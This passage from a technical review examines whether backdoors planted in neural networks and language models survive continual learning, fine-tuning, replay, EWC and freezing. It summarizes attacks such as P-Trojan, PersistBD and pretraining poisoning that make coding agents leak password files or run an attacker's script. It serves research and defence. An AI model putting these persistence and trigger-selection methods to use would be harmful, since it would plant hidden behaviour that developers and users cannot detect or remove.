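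The PBTO paper reports in its abstract that the attack's final ASR stayed high on every benchmark, while the attacks it was compared with weakened substantially. This does not show how far the others fell or which of their weaknesses came from the setting.

### The same attacks with and without task labels

In *BadGCL*, Li and colleagues measured the same attacks in the task-incremental and class-incremental settings, using the same data and learners. The attacks included graph adaptations of the latent task backdoor and of P-Trojan, the gradient-aligned attack that Cui and colleagues designed for language models.

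The table shows results after the last task on CoraFull, a dataset whose 70 classes arrive two at a time. The learner is PDGNNs, a replay method, and the attacker poisoned only the first of the 35 tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Task-incremental ASR | Class-incremental ASR | Task-incremental clean accuracy | Class-incremental clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 93 | 78 |
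| Latent task backdoor | 83 | 3 | 82 | 39 |
| P-Trojan | 89 | 68 | 85 | 59 |
| BadGCL | 99 | 99 | 93 | 78 |

Some of the difference between the two settings comes from guessing, which gives the attacker's class half the time with a task label but only about once in 70 tries, or 1.4% of the time, without one. If c is the rate expected from guessing, we can adjust for it with

(ASR − c) / (1 − c)

On this scale, the latent attack falls from 66% to 2%, so guessing explains very little of the drop. P-Trojan falls from 79% to 67%, a much smaller loss than in the raw figures, and BadGCL stays at 99%.

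The latent attack also ended at 5% or 6% in Li and colleagues' other five class-incremental tests, which covered two more datasets and a second replay learner. These results fit the PBTO paper's claim that the attack's assumption fails without task labels. But Li and colleagues didn't track neurons, and the attack also halved the learner's average clean accuracy, from 78% to 39%, although the attacker had poisoned only one task in 35. The attack might therefore have failed partly because it was poorly adapted to graphs.

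Even a perfectly adapted attack could fail for at least two reasons. The neurons holding the backdoor might have changed, as the PBTO paper suggests, or they might have stayed much the same while the logits of the new classes rose above that of the attacker's class, as in the example with the bird. To help separate these explanations, a tester could restrict the network's output to the two classes of the poisoned task after the last class-incremental task. If the attack then worked again, the backdoor would still be there and the new classes would have been hiding it. If it didn't, the network would have lost its response to the trigger.

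BadGCL's success shows that a backdoor can last in this setting even if the attacker doesn't select stable neurons or target shallow layers. The attack was still harder in this setting. When Li and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that keeps the trigger's effect steady from layer to layer, ASR fell by about four points with task labels and six without them. They also gave gradient alignment a weight of 5 in the class-incremental setting, compared with 2 in the task-incremental one. The attacker could adjust the weight because the threat model assumes they know which setting the owner uses.

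The result held when the order of tasks changed. On Reddit, a dataset of linked posts, Li and colleagues shuffled the tasks ten times and poisoned whichever came first. BadGCL's class-incremental attack success rate averaged 93%, compared with 95% for the original order.

### Earlier attacks and what they required

The PBTO paper describes its attack as the first in class-incremental learning that is both persistent and targeted. How new it is depends partly on how much access the attacker needs. PBTO's attacker hides a small number of altered examples in early training data. Jiang and colleagues' earlier attack required control of all of the pre-training, and the attacker couldn't choose among several new classes. Zhong and colleagues' checkerboard attack needed only data access and lasted through nine clean tasks, but it had no target class.

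CBACL, an attack from 2025, is also closely related. Lin and colleagues describe it as using anchor features to handle changes in the labels, but Li and colleagues note that it lets the attacker intervene repeatedly across tasks. Success under those conditions doesn't show that a backdoor survives after the attacker stops intervening.

*Attack On Prompt* (2024) is a stronger challenge to PBTO's claim to be first. It targets learners that adapt a pre-trained network through small sets of learned inputs, called prompts. The attacker doesn't know the owner's model, so they train a surrogate incremental learner and alternate between improving the trigger and updating the surrogate's prompts. The attack also has a chosen target and works through data that users supply. Optimizing a trigger against a changing surrogate therefore predates PBTO. PBTO's claim is easier to defend for networks whose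 own weights change at each update, since prompt-based learners usually keep the pre-trained weights fixed.

BadGCL is also targeted and persistent in the class-incremental setting, but its attacker knows the learning method and can change the loss and the weights during the first task. If PBTO works as well as its paper reports, it is more worrying than BadGCL for an owner who trains on outside data, because a supplier of that data could carry it out.

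### A comparison across all three settings

None of these studies tests one attack in all three continual-learning settings with the same learner and data. *BadGCL* comes closest but omits the domain-incremental setting, where every task shares the same outputs. In that setting, the attacker's class keeps receiving new clean examples, so its logit is less likely to fall, though those examples might also weaken the network's response to the trigger.

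Split CIFAR-10 would suit such a comparison because the same five pairs of classes can be used in all three settings. The learner should replay stored images, since EWC hardly prevents forgetting in the class-incremental setting. The tester could plant the same trigger in important neurons, in random neurons and in the shallow layers, and record how far the chosen weights had moved after each task. The tester would also need to measure ASR on the same images from the poisoned task each time, both with all the classes available and with only the original two. Testing the trigger on a learner that was never poisoned would show how much of that ASR the trigger causes without a backdoor.

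## Whether backdoors survive repeated fine-tuning of language models

A language model writes text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words), so updates don't add new classes that the attacker's output has to outscore. But successive updates can differ from each other far more than two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes do. For example, a user might download a small model, fine-tune it to judge whether film reviews are positive, and then train it on programming and mathematics.

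Cui and colleagues tested this sequence with P-Trojan in a paper presented at AAAI 2026. Li and colleagues later adapted the attack to graphs. In P-Trojan, the attacker acts only before releasing the model and relies on the choice of trigger to make the backdoor last.

### Choosing a trigger that clean training strengthens

P-Trojan's backdoor makes the model reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" when a prompt ends with a short string of tokens. An ordinary attacker would pick a few rare tokens and train the model to respond to them. P-Trojan's attacker first searches for tokens with which backdoor training changes the model in much the same direction as training on the clean task does.

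The first-order formula that *BadCLIP++* also relies on shows why this should help. Let L_b be the loss on triggered prompts, L_c the loss on clean ones, g_b and g_c their gradients, and η the learning rate. After one clean training step,

L_b(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η g_b · g_c = L_b(θ) − η ‖g_b‖ ‖g_c‖ cos φ

Here φ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine, the gradient similarity, is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both gradients have length 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, a similarity of 0.6 means that one training step on clean data lowers the backdoor loss by 0.006, so the user strengthens the backdoor without training on the trigger.

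The attacker can't choose the user's data but can change the gradient on a triggered prompt by changing the trigger's tokens. The search estimates which positions in the trigger affect the similarity most and shortlists replacement tokens for them. It then tries random combinations of these tokens and keeps the one with the highest similarity. The triggers had 3 tokens for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 10 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 15 for LLaMA3.2-1B.

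After choosing the trigger, the attacker implants it by ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. The preprint reports a poison ratio of 40%, with 2,000 poisoned examples. Such a high ratio would be easy to notice in a shared dataset, but only the attacker sees this data.

### Results after two rounds of fine-tuning

In the first round, the user trains the model on clean data from SST-2, the task the attacker targeted. The second round uses GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Cui and colleagues used 5,000 examples each from SST-2 and GSM8K and 467 from MBPP, and made three passes through the data.

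The experiments compared P-Trojan with three other attacks. BadNet, a text version of the BadNets patch, uses a fixed string of rare tokens as its trigger. BadNet-CE chooses the trigger tokens that make the attacker's reply most likely, without using the clean gradients. BadEdit changes the model's weights directly, using only 15 prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent at release, after fine-tuning on the sentiment data, and after fine-tuning on the mathematics and code.

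| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 → 70 → 10 | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| BadNet-CE | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| BadEdit | 69 → 48 → 51 | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

BadNet is a weak comparison on the 1.5B model because it worked less than half the time even before the user fine-tuned the model. BadNet-CE is a better one because it also had an optimized trigger and started at a 100% success rate on every model. Its success rate still fell to between 15% and 29%, so optimizing the trigger to make the backdoor easy to learn was not enough to make it last.

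BadEdit's persistence ratio after both rounds was 98% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 100% on LLaMA3.2-1B, almost as high as P-Trojan's, but its attack success rate was only 52% and 55%. On LLaMA3.2-1B that rate rose from 49%, which would make the ratio 112%, so Cui and colleagues seem to have capped it. They ran BadEdit in its original setup, which may have had a different target output. If that output was a sentiment label, a model without the backdoor would give it on about half of a balanced test set, and a steady 50% would be very weak evidence that the backdoor had survived.

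The order of the two rounds made little difference to P-Trojan. When the user trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics and code first, the ASR was 99%, and it fell only to 98% after training on the sentiment data. The ASR stayed at 100% when the attacker targeted GSM8K instead of SST-2, and when the user fine-tuned on SST-5, a sentiment task with five grades instead of two.

These results are strong, but the conditions were favourable to the backdoor. In the second round, the user replayed clean SST-2 examples alongside the new tasks, and without this replay the ASR on Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 67%. The sequence was also short, with two rounds and about 10,500 distinct training examples, excluding the replayed ones. Cui and colleagues don't report how the optimized triggers affect an unpoisoned model.

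They also claim that P-Trojan preserves accuracy on clean tasks, but it didn't in every run. After both rounds of fine-tuning, the backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 41% of GSM8K problems, compared with 58.9% for the same model without a backdoor. Its sentiment accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 93.6% for the clean model. An owner with a clean copy to compare would notice the 18-point gap in mathematics. The backdoor may not be the cause, though, because the poisoned model solved 57% to 58% of the problems when the rounds came in the opposite order. The two smaller models scored slightly higher on GSM8K with P-Trojan than without a backdoor.

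Some backdoors can partly survive fine-tuning without gradient alignment. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes an attack in which the length of the input triggers the model to reveal its hidden instructions. After clean fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor. A backdoor may survive fine-tuning on an unrelated task more easily than training on the task that the attacker poisoned.

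### What gradient similarity leaves out

To support their theory, Cui and colleagues compared the gradients of two triggers with those of the clean sentiment task before training on that task. P-Trojan's gradients had a similarity of 0.60, and its attack success rate stayed at 100% after the training. BadNet's had a similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70%. Cui and colleagues describe BadNet's gradients as conflicting with the clean task's, but 0.20 is positive, so according to the first-order formula, clean training should have strengthened BadNet's backdoor too, only more slowly.

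A bound that they derive for larger updates explains part of this:

L_b(θ + δ) ≤ L_b(θ) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG cos φ

Δ is the largest size the weight change δ can have, G limits the size of the gradients, and β and υ are positive constants. The squared term grows faster than the one containing the similarity, so the bound excludes a rise in the backdoor loss only as long as

Δ ≤ 2υG cos φ / β

All else equal, a similarity of 0.6 lets the weights move three times as far as a similarity of 0.2 before this guarantee stops holding. BadNet's weights may have moved too far during training while P-Trojan's did not. Cui and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved or estimate the constants, so this is only a possibility.

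The similarity also does not depend on the length of the gradients. When a backdoor works almost every time, its loss is close to the minimum and g_b is close to zero, so one clean step has hardly any first-order effect on the backdoor, whatever the angle. The damage from a longer series of steps depends mostly on the curvature of the backdoor loss, as in Zhang and colleagues' account of Neurotoxin.

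Another difficulty is that the attacker measures similarity between gradients with respect to the model's internal representation of the tokens after its last layer, while the user's training changes the weights. The main text uses the representation because the full set of weights is so large, but gradients that are similar there may not be similar with respect to the weights. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a similarity of 0.8. If converting them to weight gradients shrinks the first component to a tenth, they become (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1), with a similarity of about −0.8. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the same conversion applies to both gradients and preserves the angle between them, although a triggered prompt and a clean one generally have different conversions. The paper's pseudocode computes gradients with respect to the weights instead, so it isn't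 clear which kind of similarity the reported 0.20 and 0.60 are.

P-Trojan's backdoor lasted longer than BadNet-CE's, and alignment is a reasonable explanation. But an attacker or defender couldn't use the similarity alone to predict whether a given backdoor will survive.

### How firmly the model learned the backdoor

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, add a second factor, the strength of the backdoor before clean training starts. They use the same first-order expansion, in which the loss after a step depends on the loss before it as well as on the gradients. They define strength as

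S = −log(L_b + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A backdoor loss of 0.00002 gives a strength of about 10.8, and one of 0.0000006 gives about 14.3. In both cases the model would produce the attacker's output practically every time, so the ASR at release can't tell the two apart. This could help explain BadNet's decline, since its backdoor and P-Trojan's both started at 100% on the smallest model but may have had very different losses.

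Their other factor, compatibility, is the part of the clean gradient that points along the backdoor's gradient:

C = g_b · g_c / ‖g_b‖

Zhan and colleagues varied backdoor strength and compatibility separately, as far as they could, by adding small trained adjustments to one backdoored model. With compatibility held close to zero, the attack success rate (ASR) after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. With strength held nearly constant, ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. The first result is more informative because it means that a backdoor can last without help from the clean gradients.

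The tested models were programming agents that read files and ran commands to fix software. A particular comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The developer fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of successful work, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks instead of showing it the answers.

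Zhan and colleagues also built an attack, PersistBD, that increases both factors before release while keeping the trigger fixed. It trains the model to have a low clean loss at a point slightly displaced in the direction that strengthens the backdoor. If ĝ_b is the backdoor's gradient scaled to length 1 and ε is now the size of the displacement, then

L_c(θ − εĝ_b) ≈ L_c(θ) − εC

so lowering the left side tends to raise C. The attack also lowers the backdoor loss directly and keeps the model's ordinary behaviour in place. The attacker needs to know the kind of work the developer will train on, but not the data. The table gives both factors at release and the ASR in percent after each stage of clean training.

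| Model | Backdoor | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8 | 7 |
| 3B | PersistBD | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21 | 22 |
| 7B | Ordinary | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20 | 20 |
| 7B | PersistBD | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74 | 76 |
| 30B | Ordinary | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7 | 8 |
| 30B | PersistBD | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37 | 36 |

The ordinary backdoors all started at 100%, so clean fine-tuning removed most of their effect, as the erasure view predicts. Further fine-tuning on the same data weakened the 7B model's backdoor but didn't eliminate it. Strength and compatibility also rank the three backdoors fairly well, since the 7B model's backdoor was highest on both and survived best.

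Strength and compatibility predict persistence less well for PersistBD. The 30B model had the highest strength and compatibility of all, but its attack success rate (ASR) ended at half that of the 7B model. All three PersistBD models had positive compatibility, so according to the first-order formula, clean training should have strengthened their backdoors. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula describes only the first training step and that gradients can change direction over the thousands of steps that follow.

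The PersistBD ablations don't show how much compatibility contributes to the backdoor's persistence. Without the compatibility term, the attack success rate fell to zero during the first pass over the clean data. But that model also tried to send the file in 99% of cases where the trigger was absent. The clean examples therefore directly contradicted the behaviour, which would be enough to erase it.

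Reinforcement learning changed the attack success rate (ASR) by at most two percentage points in the main test. It ran for only 150 steps, compared with 3,000 updates for fine-tuning, so this doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is inherently worse at erasing backdoors. Zhan and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning sometimes strengthens backdoors. For example, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% in a test that placed the trigger as early as possible. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the six-prompt difference could easily be chance. They leave open whether the increases would recur.

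The 30B scenario is also somewhat implausible, because few developers would keep building on a model that had lost so much ability. Planting the ordinary backdoor cut the share of programming tasks the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the developer's training never restored that share. The 7B case is more realistic, because the original model solved none of the tasks and the backdoored version reached 9% by the end.

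### Backdoors planted during pre-training

P-Trojan and PersistBD both require the attacker to control the released model. Someone who can only put text on the web might still plant a backdoor during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge collection of documents. The backdoor would then have to survive the rest of pre-training and everything the developer does afterwards.

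In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a backdoor persists through further pre-training on clean text. They resumed pre-training from saved copies of the open model Pythia-6.9B and added a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. In one test, they trained the model on five batches of poisoned text near the end of pre-training, then on about 1,000 clean batches to finish. The backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches.

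A logarithmic decline is fast at first and then very slow. If the ASR falls 10 points between the 10th and 100th clean steps, it falls another 10 by the 1,000th, and the next 10 take 9,000 more. An owner who judged by the early drop would therefore expect the backdoor to disappear sooner than it will. An early drop can also mislead when comparing how long backdoors last. Souly and colleagues planted two backdoors using different mixtures of poisoned and clean data, and the one that weakened faster at first was the stronger after 3,000 steps.

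Clean pre-training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that merely resembled the trigger. This nearly stopped during the clean steps, while the response to the real trigger declined only slowly. A tester who tries likely triggers would therefore have a better chance of finding the backdoor before clean training than after it.

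Enough clean fine-tuning did erase a backdoor in another of their experiments. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, then continued training on harmless instruction data. After 100,000 clean examples, the ASR was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples they had used. P-Trojan was tested against only slightly more than a tenth as many different examples, and nobody has reported whether it would survive 100,000.

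Far fewer examples were enough to weaken the backdoor when they contradicted the attacker's output. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, and at least 100 of these examples brought the ASR below 30%. Similar training brought Pythia's ASR almost to zero. None of the examples contained the trigger, but they taught the model not to answer in German, the behavior the backdoor produced. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's aim couldn't count on having such data.

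Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to insert a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This result doesn't show how many documents a backdoor needs to survive later training, and the researchers left open whether one would survive realistic training after pre-training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested this by pre-training Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents in three clean stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download and run the attacker's script.

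Most of the successful poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, which stated that the trigger calls for the attacker's command. In most conditions, these documents worked better than example conversations in which an assistant carried out the command. Hu and colleagues reason that clean training can teach an agent how to use its tools without correcting a false belief about when to use them.

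When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the 4B model's backdoor success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the rates at the same stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, so these rates reflect a backdoor.

They aren't comparable with P-Trojan's, however, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

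1 − (1 − p)³²

A value of 92.7% requires a p of only about 8%, and 10.5% requires about 0.35%. The measure makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once among many users, but a backdoor could score 93% and still fail most of the time.

The persistence ratio works badly here too. Attack success was low straight after pre-training because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format it needed to act on the trigger, and it rose once clean fine-tuning taught the model that format. The ratio would be well above 100%, even though the clean data probably didn't strengthen the link between trigger and command. A developer who tested only the pre-trained model would have underestimated the danger.

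Larger models were more vulnerable in these experiments. After all three stages, the file-path trigger succeeded 13.1% of the time in the 0.6B model, 51.9% in the 1.7B model and 92.7% in the 4B model. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues that also found backdoors more persistent in larger models. But the ordinary backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' agents survived best in the middle-sized model, and BadNet survived best in the smallest of Cui and colleagues' three models. Most widely used models are far larger than any of these, and the trends are too inconsistent to predict how well backdoors would survive in them.

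The amount of poison also matters. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' attacker had to place about 100 million tokens in the training data, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents came to about 420,000. Hu and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly and colleagues' total. The backdoor's success rate in the 4B model was still above zero after the clean stages, so a backdoor planted with that little text can leave some trace in the finished agent.

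## Whether methods that protect old knowledge also protect the trigger

In Cui and colleagues' experiments, P-Trojan's success rate was much higher when the user replayed clean film reviews during later fine-tuning than when the user did not. A method meant to preserve an old task can apparently help preserve a backdoor too. But EWC, LwF, replay and freezing each preserve something different, and the response to a trigger may or may not depend on what a given method preserves.

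### EWC and the data behind its importance scores

EWC penalizes changes to a weight in proportion to its Fisher importance, so it protects a backdoor only if the weights behind the backdoor have high scores. The owner calculates these scores from a set of examples. For each example, the calculation draws a label according to the model's own probabilities and measures how steeply the log-probability of that label changes with the weight. The weight's importance is the average of the squares of these slopes. If a share α of the examples contain the trigger, the average has two parts:

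F = (1 − α) F_clean + α F_trigger

A weight that affects the output only when a black square is present has an F_clean of about zero. Its importance score comes entirely from the poisoned examples, so an owner who calculates importance from clean data does not protect it.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A new task pulls a weight toward a new value, the curvature of the new task's loss is 1, and the penalty strength λ is 10. The total loss is lowest when the weight has moved this fraction of the way:

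1 / (1 + λF)

Suppose the weight's importance is 4 on triggered images and 0 on clean ones. If the owner used only triggered images, F would be 4 and the weight would move 2% of the way. With a poison ratio of 5%, F is 0.2 and the weight moves 33% of the way. With clean data, F is 0 and the weight moves all the way. EWC may therefore protect the trigger much less than it protects the clean task, even when its scores come from poisoned data.

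A firmly learned backdoor may get even less protection, because Fisher importance shrinks as the model becomes more certain. With two classes, one example contributes p(1 − p)s² to a weight's importance score, where p is the probability of the attacker's class and s is how fast the difference between the two logits changes with that weight. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 when p is 90%, but only about 0.0001 when p is 99.99%. Clean images that the network classifies with near certainty also contribute little, but most datasets include some harder images that keep the clean scores up.

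SI's scores shouldn't shrink this way, because they add up how much each weight lowered the loss over all of training. SI also computes them during training, so an owner who trained on poisoned data can't recalculate them later from clean examples.

Research on watermarks has tested EWC with importance scores calculated from clean data. A watermark is a set of unusual examples with chosen labels, which a model's owner includes in training to be able to prove later that a copy is theirs. Some watermarks use a fixed pattern blended into images and work the same way as backdoors. In *REFIT*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) tried to remove watermarks by fine-tuning on clean data at a high learning rate. They added EWC to preserve accuracy and calculated importance from the fine-tuning data.

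For most kinds of watermark, EWC raised clean-task accuracy by nearly one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by up to three on CIFAR-100, compared with fine-tuning alone. Even with EWC, the model's accuracy on the watermark examples fell below the level needed to prove ownership, which was 20% for most watermarks on CIFAR-10.

*Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) disputes how general this is, reporting that the same method often failed to remove watermarks made from noise or unrelated images and that the outcome depended heavily on the learning rate. The clean scores may have protected some of the weights behind those watermarks, or the training steps may have been too small to change them. Later work still relies on the same principle. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo and Rahnavard, 2024) uses Fisher information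 to retain clean knowledge while removing a backdoor, and reports state-of-the-art results on a benchmark of 14 attacks.

Guo and colleagues choose the neurons for the latent task backdoor by their Fisher importance on the attacked task's clean examples. EWC would therefore protect these neurons even if the owner removed every poisoned image before calculating the importance scores.

### LwF and outputs on clean images

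LwF's penalty covers only the network's outputs on the new task's clean images, which probably explains why ordinary triggers faded under it. But matching outputs can pass on a backdoor even when none of the images contain the trigger. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained new networks to match the outputs of ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with a different backdoor. When they used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the backdoors didn't carry over. When they used three methods that don't need the original training data, between three and eight of the ten backdoors carried over, with attack success rates above 90%.

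Two of the three methods generate images on which the old and new networks disagree, and these images can resemble the trigger. The third cuts patches from a single unrelated image. The poisoned network is not used to make these patches, but some backdoors still carried over, so its probabilities for ordinary patches must have contained information about the trigger.

It isn't clear which of these results applies to LwF. The birds and cats are ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but they aren't from classes the old network knows. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) reports that distillation on clean images transfers a network's normal behaviour without the backdoor, and that images from outside the training classes can also be used.

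Experiments on language models suggest that whether a backdoor carries over depends on whether the clean data partly activate the trigger. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) distilled models whose backdoor made them refuse any request containing the trigger. They trained some of the new models on the old model's written answers and others on its full output probabilities, which is closer to what LwF does. The table gives the percentage of triggered requests that the new models refused, for the trigger that carried over best.

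| Old model | New model | Before distillation | Trained on answers | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 3 | 69 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-2B | 1.5 | 0 | 56.5 |

None of the new models saw an example of the backdoor. But the trigger consisted of the words "name", "difference" and "many", which Mansurov and colleagues chose because they were frequent in the distillation data. Ordinary questions would often contain one of them. When the researchers used prompts for number sequences instead of ordinary requests, matching the probabilities led to a refusal rate of at most 9%.

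*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), which developed this kind of trigger, found that existing language-model backdoors don't reliably survive distillation. It argues that each common word slightly changes the old model's probabilities, and that the new model learns the trigger from these changes. By the same reasoning, LwF might preserve an orange ball as a trigger if the new task's photographs contained other round or orange objects. It would be less likely to preserve a small square of fixed pixels, because ordinary photographs rarely contain anything similar.

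LwF also differs from all of these experiments because it starts with a network that already has the backdoor, while the distilled models had to learn it from scratch. If distillation fails to pass on a backdoor, that doesn't mean LwF would erase one. The network might keep its response to the trigger simply because training on the new task doesn't change the weights that produce it.

### Poison in replay buffers

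Replay can preserve a backdoor more directly, by storing some of the poisoned examples and training on them again. If the owner fills a buffer with n random examples from a task with poison ratio α, the chance that it contains no poison is

(1 − α)ⁿ

At a poison ratio of 5%, a buffer of 200 images contains ten poisoned images on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 28,000. At 0.1%, the average is 0.2 images, and the chance of none is 82%. An attacker who uses very little poison to avoid detection will therefore often fail to get any into a small buffer.

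Even one stored poisoned image might help preserve a backdoor. In experience replay as van de Ven and colleagues ran it, the first of five tasks still contributes a fifth of the loss during training on the last, so one of its 200 stored images would contribute 0.1% of the loss. That is twice the ongoing poison ratio of 0.05% that kept a CIFAR-10 backdoor working through 14 updates in the drift experiments. The comparison is rough because the drift experiments supplied new poisoned images at each update. A network that sees the same image repeatedly could memorize it without responding to the trigger on other images.

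A-GEM gets less protection from the same buffer, because it only prevents the average loss on the stored examples from rising. Suppose 5% of them are poisoned, and a training step raises the loss on those by 0.5 while lowering the loss on the clean ones by 0.05. The average changes by

0.05 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.05 = −0.0225

The average loss has fallen, so A-GEM allows the step even though it damages the backdoor. Ordinary replay keeps training on the stored poisoned images, which would tend to repair such damage. Generative replay stores no images, but its generator can reproduce the trigger, as it did in the checkerboard experiments.

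If the owner fills the replay buffer with examples known to be clean, replay can't retrain the model on poisoned data. Replay then protects the backdoor only if training on clean examples also preserves or strengthens the model's response to the trigger.

### P-Trojan with replay and with freezing

Cui and colleagues tested this with P-Trojan, a backdoor attack in which the attacker chooses the trigger so that clean training strengthens it. They fine-tuned a backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B model on mathematics and code in three ways: with no protection, with replay of clean film reviews, and with FREEZE, which keeps some of the weights fixed. The table gives the results in percent.

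| Method | Attack success rate | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updating | 67 | 80.8 | 46 | 45.8 |
| Replay of clean reviews | 100 | 87.8 | 41 | 46.2 |
| Freezing | 100 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 9.8 |

This is the most direct evidence that protecting an old task can protect a trigger, because all three cases used the same model and backdoor. The replayed reviews contained no poison, so the higher success rate can't have come from repeating the attacker's examples. Plain updating weakened both the model's ability to judge reviews and its response to the trigger. With replay, the model lost less of that ability and none of its response to the trigger.

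The result doesn't extend to every backdoor. In the main experiment, the user also replayed clean reviews to models with ordinary triggers. Every BadNet or BadNet-CE trigger that still worked when the replay began then lost most of its effect. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, BadNet-CE fell from 91% to 15%.

These ordinary triggers had no special connection to the clean task, which probably explains why replaying that task didn't preserve them. But Cui and colleagues tested only P-Trojan without replay, so replay may still have slowed the decline of the ordinary triggers. They conclude that methods for preserving knowledge also strengthen backdoors, but their results support this only for a trigger designed to benefit from clean training.

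Freezing doesn't depend on such a connection. If every weight between the input and the output is frozen, the network must respond to the trigger exactly as before, but if only some are frozen, training the rest can change how the network uses the signal that the trigger produces. Chen and colleagues found that retraining only the output layer wasn't enough to remove a watermark, which suggests that the frozen layers kept the watermark examples distinct enough for the output layer to still recognize them. Lin and colleagues' concern about frozen modules is based on the same principle.

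Freezing kept the model from learning most of what the user wanted to teach it. The model solved only 9.8% of the programming tasks, compared with about 46% under the other two methods. It still did well on mathematics, scoring 58.2%, close to the 58.9% of a model without a backdoor. An owner who cared mainly about mathematics might therefore regard FREEZE as the best of the three methods and keep a backdoor that worked every time.

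### Continual-learning methods in the attacker's hands

Attackers can also use these methods before they release a model. In the two-task attack that Pham and colleagues published in 2024, the first task trains the model on a mix of clean and poisoned images. The second task uses only clean images, as the owner's later fine-tuning will, while a continual-learning method protects the backdoor. The owner then fine-tunes the released model without such a method.

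The experiments used EWC, A-GEM and Anchoring, which penalizes changes in the network's logits on clean images. EWC's importance scores came from the poisoned first task. A-GEM's buffer contained 512 examples from the same task, of which about 50 would have carried the trigger at the poison ratio of 10%. The full attack also trains the first task with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which searches for weights where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly.

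To isolate the effect of the continual-learning methods, Pham and colleagues repeated the attack without SAM, using BadNets and a ResNet-18. The owner had 5% of the training images and used one of three defences: fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01; neural attention distillation (NAD), which uses a fine-tuned copy of the network to guide further fine-tuning; or FT-SAM, which fine-tunes with SAM. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, in percent.

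| Attacker's training | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, NAD | CIFAR-10, FT-SAM | Traffic signs, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, clean and poisoned together | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Two stages, no protection | 23 | 42 | 3 | 43 |
| Two stages, EWC | 41 | 80 | 6 | 87 |
| Two stages, A-GEM | 51 | 74 | 14 | 94 |
| Two stages, Anchoring | 86 | 58 | 9 | 93 |

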